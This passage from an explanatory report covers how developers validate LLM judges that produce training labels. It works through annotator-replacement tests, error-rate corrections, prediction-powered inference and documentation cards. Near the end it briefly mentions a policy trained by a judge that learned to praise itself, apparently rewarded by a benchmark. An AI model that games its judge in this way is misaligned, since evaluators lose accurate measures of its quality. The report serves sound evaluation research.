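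Practical guides often recommend much smaller samples. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide for developers evaluating an application, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples. The developer revises the judge's prompt until it matches, say, 85% of the ratings, then tests it on 20 new examples. A judge that is right only 70% of the time would still match at least 17 of those 20 about 11% of the time. The guide also recommends bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the same examples. This shows how unstable the score is, but it can't reveal errors on kinds of response missing from the examples. A test like this can catch a badly written prompt, but it isn't enough to certify labels for training.

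### Can the judge replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether agreement is high enough, which a developer can't determine from an agreement rate alone. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one annotator, $j$, and compares that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. For item $i$, let $S_i(\cdot)$ be the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. The test then calculates

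$$\rho_j^f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[S_i(\text{judge}) \ge S_i(j)\big], \qquad \rho_j^h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[S_i(j) \ge S_i(\text{judge})\big]$$

Here $\rho_j^f$ is how often the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ is how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge "wins" against $j$ if a statistical test supports

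$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The test repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if its winning rate $\omega$, the share of annotators it beats, is at least one half.

Suppose that $\rho_j^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.85 on 100 items. The annotator leads by 0.05, and after allowing for chance the lead could be as large as 0.15. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to replace. The judge would therefore win against an expert but not against a crowdworker. This makes the test more lenient on specialist tasks, where a wrong label may do the most harm, so a developer may want a smaller $\varepsilon$ for them.

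None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the common claim that LLM judges match people. GPT-4o did best on average but didn't win against any of the three experts. There were only about two human labels per item, so the models' failure to pass doesn't prove that they couldn't replace the experts.

The original test also needs the same annotators to label every item, while large projects often spread the work across many people. Omar and colleagues' newer version drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the agreement within the two panels. The judge passes if the following holds with 95% confidence:

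$$R_m + 0.1\,(1-R_h) > R_h$$

$R_h$ is the chance-corrected agreement of the all-human panel, and $R_m$ is the agreement of the panel that includes the judge, measured the same way. On MultiPref, a set of preferences between text responses, $R_h$ was 0.28, so the judge could lower agreement by up to 0.07 and still pass. On a dataset about loneliness, $R_h$ was 0.90, so the judge could lower agreement by only 0.01, and no judge passed.

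Across 20 datasets, judges passed the check in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. On one dataset that also had known correct answers, the check passed eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. About 100 items were often enough. Labeling 100 items three times each would cost $390 at the lower price, which makes this one of the cheapest useful checks.

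For preference labels, though, passing the test can mean little, because when people barely agree, a judge can replace one of them without making things noticeably worse. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when $R_h$ is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with people, so edited responses are still needed.

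### Correcting an average

Two other tools use a small set of human labels to correct a figure that a judge produced. One corrects for the judge's known error rates, as Jain and colleagues did. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the share of responses that are good, $\theta$, as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

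where $\hat p$ is the share that the judge accepts, $\hat q_1$ is the share of good responses that it accepts, and $\hat q_0$ is the share of bad responses that it rejects. If the judge accepts 90% of good responses, rejects 70% of bad ones and accepts 60% overall, the corrected estimate is 50%.

The correction adds uncertainty because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. With human labels for 100 good and 100 bad responses, the margin of error in this example is about 9 points, however many responses the judge scores. If people instead labelled 200 random responses and the developer ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. When half the responses are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the human labels alone. No judge that Lee and colleagues tested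 on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example accepted 95% of responses, the estimate would be 108%. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) relied on uncorrected accuracies because 30 of its 35 corrected ones came out above 100%.

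A judge's error rates measured on one model's responses may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when Qwen 2.5 wrote the answers and 0.09 when Gemma 3 did. Using the error rates measured on one model's answers for the other's can even reverse which model appears better. A developer therefore can't safely apply error rates measured on an early policy to a later one.

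Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It starts from the human result on a labelled sample and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on a much larger set:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the average human label in the sample, and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's averages on the sample and on the large set. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer the longer response. In a sample of 683 pairs, people choose it 50% of the time and the judge 62%. Across all 100,000 pairs, the judge chooses it 60% of the time, so the sample has a slightly higher share of pairs that favour the longer response. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting this 2-point difference from the human rate gives an estimate of 48%, so the judge chooses the longer response about 12 percentage points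 too often.

The original method fixes $\lambda$ at 1, which can give a less precise answer than the human labels alone when the judge is inaccurate. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) instead adjusts $\lambda$ to the quality of the judge. If the judge and people agree 80% of the time and each choose the longer response about half the time, 683 human labels become as informative as about 1,070. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, 2024) found that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can more than double the effective number of human labels, and the savings in practice were smaller. This limit could easily apply to a policy that judges itself.

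The human-labelled sample has to represent the larger set. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications assume that earlier preferences don't influence which items people label next. So human labels don't fit the basic formula if a developer picked the pairs because the judge seemed unsure about them.

Both tools correct only an average, not individual training labels, so the policy would still train on the wrong labels. *DeDPO* (2026) builds a debiasing correction into the DPO loss for image generators, and the resulting models matched or beat models trained entirely on human labels. The correction improves the average signal the policy learns from, but the wrong labels remain in the dataset, and anyone who reuses it without the correction will train on them.

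### LLJ Cards and Google's guidance

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide a form for documenting how a team designed and tested a judge. Its 45 questions fall under five cards:

| Card | Questions | What a developer would document for training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | The task, the source of the data and the people affected |
| Evaluation Criteria | 9 | What "better" means, and what the criteria miss |
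| LLJ Prototyping | 9 | The judges and prompts tried, and whether the test set had hard cases |
| LLJ Pipeline | 10 | The judge's exact version, prompt and scoring method |
| LLJ Evaluation | 8 | Validity results, results by subgroup and plans for later checks |

The cards cover training as well as evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues say that one way to test the validity of a judge that supplies training labels is to train a model on those labels and have people assess the model. They also warn that teams often assume earlier studies have validated a judge for a new task.

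The form makes omissions easier to see, but it sets no minimum sample or pass mark. A developer could answer "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?" with a yes and a result from 50 pairs. The cards would be more useful for training labels if developers had to add the sample size, the agreement rate and the flip rate.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges has three parts. Developers should score the same output several times to test stability, and compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa. They should also use several judges, including some that each assess a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

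Google also suggests that comparing different models' verdicts can help spot declining quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but the Rwandan study showed that agreement is weaker evidence.

### Is a test of the finished model enough?

A developer might reasonably test only the trained model, without checking the labels, since people will use the model. Google's 2023 experiment suggests that some label errors do no visible harm. Testing the model can also catch problems that no check of individual labels would, such as the repeated mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models.

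But a final test catches only the failures it is designed to detect, and it may reward the same features as the training judge, as Arena-Hard may have done with Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy. Blind comparisons by people would be a better test, although they can miss rare failures. A problem that occurs in one response in 1,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a sample of 385.

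The same objection applies to some checks on labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against measured biases, but acknowledges that the guarantee can mislead if developers overlook a larger bias. Tests with edited responses can mislead in the same way. Human relabelling depends less on guessing the fault in advance, because an annotator can reject a response for a reason the developer never considered.

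Checking a $900 sample of labels can also reveal a bias before the developer pays for the training run. A final test reveals it afterwards, when the model's outputs may already be in another model's training data, and may not show whether the judge, the prompts or the starting model caused it. A developer needs the final test either way, but checking the labels helps most when another LLM judge scores that test.
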